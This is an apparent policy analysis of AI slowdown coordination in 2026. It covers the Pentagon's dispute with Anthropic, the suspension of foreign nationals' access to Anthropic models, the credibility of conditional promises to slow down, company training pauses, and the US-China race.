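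American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, and companies are unlikely to be held liable for obeying one. The July letter and Amodei's proposed legislation are therefore legally safer than a private agreement on the pace of development. OpenAI's proposal is riskier because it relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role. An international agreement carried out through domestic law would avoid most of this risk, which gives developers who sincerely want to slow down another reason to support one.

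### How Washington has put pressure on Anthropic

Two disputes from 2026 show what a government can do to a developer it disagrees with. Both are domestic cases in which the state could change the rules the company operates under, so they are only indirect evidence about bargaining between two states.

Early in the year, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models in autonomous kill chains, systems that select and attack targets without a human decision. The company said the technology was not reliable enough to avoid harming Americans. The department canceled its contract with Anthropic and eventually made one with OpenAI that allowed this use, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Also, a new open letter advocating for pro-human values and control*. The department also declared Anthropic a threat to the American supply chain, under a power it normally uses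 against foreign adversaries, the Miami Herald reported.

The department's leverage came partly from having another supplier. Anthropic could also fall back on selling to businesses and going to court. In March it won an order blocking a ban on government use of its technology, after arguing that the ban could cost it billions of dollars. A few weeks later Bessent publicly praised its Mythos model as a breakthrough in the race with China (The Star, *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, 2026). A company can be on bad terms with one department and good terms with another, so the Pentagon's hostility does not rule out the possibility that Anthropic has captured its regulators, though some commentators take it as evidence against capture.

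Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a poor guide to how Beijing would respond to pressure, because China could not ask an American judge to lift a chip control as Anthropic did with the ban. The dispute is more useful as evidence about American commitments. In November, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Chinese officials could reasonably ask how that agreement fits with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which had insisted on something similar.

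The other case is the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic models in June 2026. It concerned who could use the models at all, whereas the Pentagon dispute was about what a customer could do with them. The suspension came in the same month as Trump's order on voluntary testing, so the government was putting heavy pressure on one company while asking very little of the industry as a whole. Because Anthropic had already barred Chinese-owned companies from its services in 2025, the suspension probably mattered more to people from countries other than China.

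A government that accepted limits on its own AI industry in return for access to American models would rely on a supply that Washington could interrupt. China may have drawn a similar lesson from the changes in American chip policy. Such a government might ask for copies of the models that it could run itself, but American developers would be very reluctant to hand them over.

### Promises to slow down if others do

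Developers often say that they would slow down if their competitors did. This can be useful to negotiators, because it suggests that a company objects to falling behind and might accept a rule that applied to everyone. But if its competitors will never slow down, a company can make this promise without ever having to act on it.

A company's promise to slow down if others do is more informative when an agreement is more likely. Suppose a company gains 1 point of goodwill by making the promise. If the others do slow down, a company that secretly prefers racing loses 5 points, whether it slows down too or breaks its word. Such a company will make the promise whenever it puts the chance of the others slowing down below 20%. If the chance is 5%, sincere and insincere companies will both promise, and negotiators learn nothing. Only a company that wants a joint slowdown will promise when the chance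 is 40%.

The companies' statements in September fell well short of this standard. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours, but none named a rate of progress they would accept. Musk wrote "Dario is right" a month after helping to defeat the self-regulator. OpenAI's November proposal is better because it names a measure. But it has no initial limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty, so a company could endorse it without knowing what it would have to give up.

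Companies' unilateral actions are better evidence. Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. These steps suggest that a leading developer can stop for weeks without disaster, though outsiders cannot measure how much the delays set the companies back. Each company also had its own reasons to fix its security. The pauses are weak evidence about whether either company would accept a delay of a year.

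Whether a conditional promise would work also depends on who "the others" are. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with four possible outcomes. Both countries may pause, or both may race. In the third outcome, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will take advantage, and a believable conditional promise could help. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. A promise from the leader would change nothing there, because the follower would not meet the condition. In the model, the follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if its chip supply is cut. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, which relies heavily on chip controls.

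American companies may be able to slow down modestly even if China does not. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for six months, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. If these estimates are right, the objection that American companies can't slow down until China does is weak against a delay of a few months but stronger against a long pause.

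Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. In the November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. A verified agreement with China would remove only the first reason. A negotiator who assumed Anthropic would support a pause once China agreed to one could therefore agree to terms the company still opposed.
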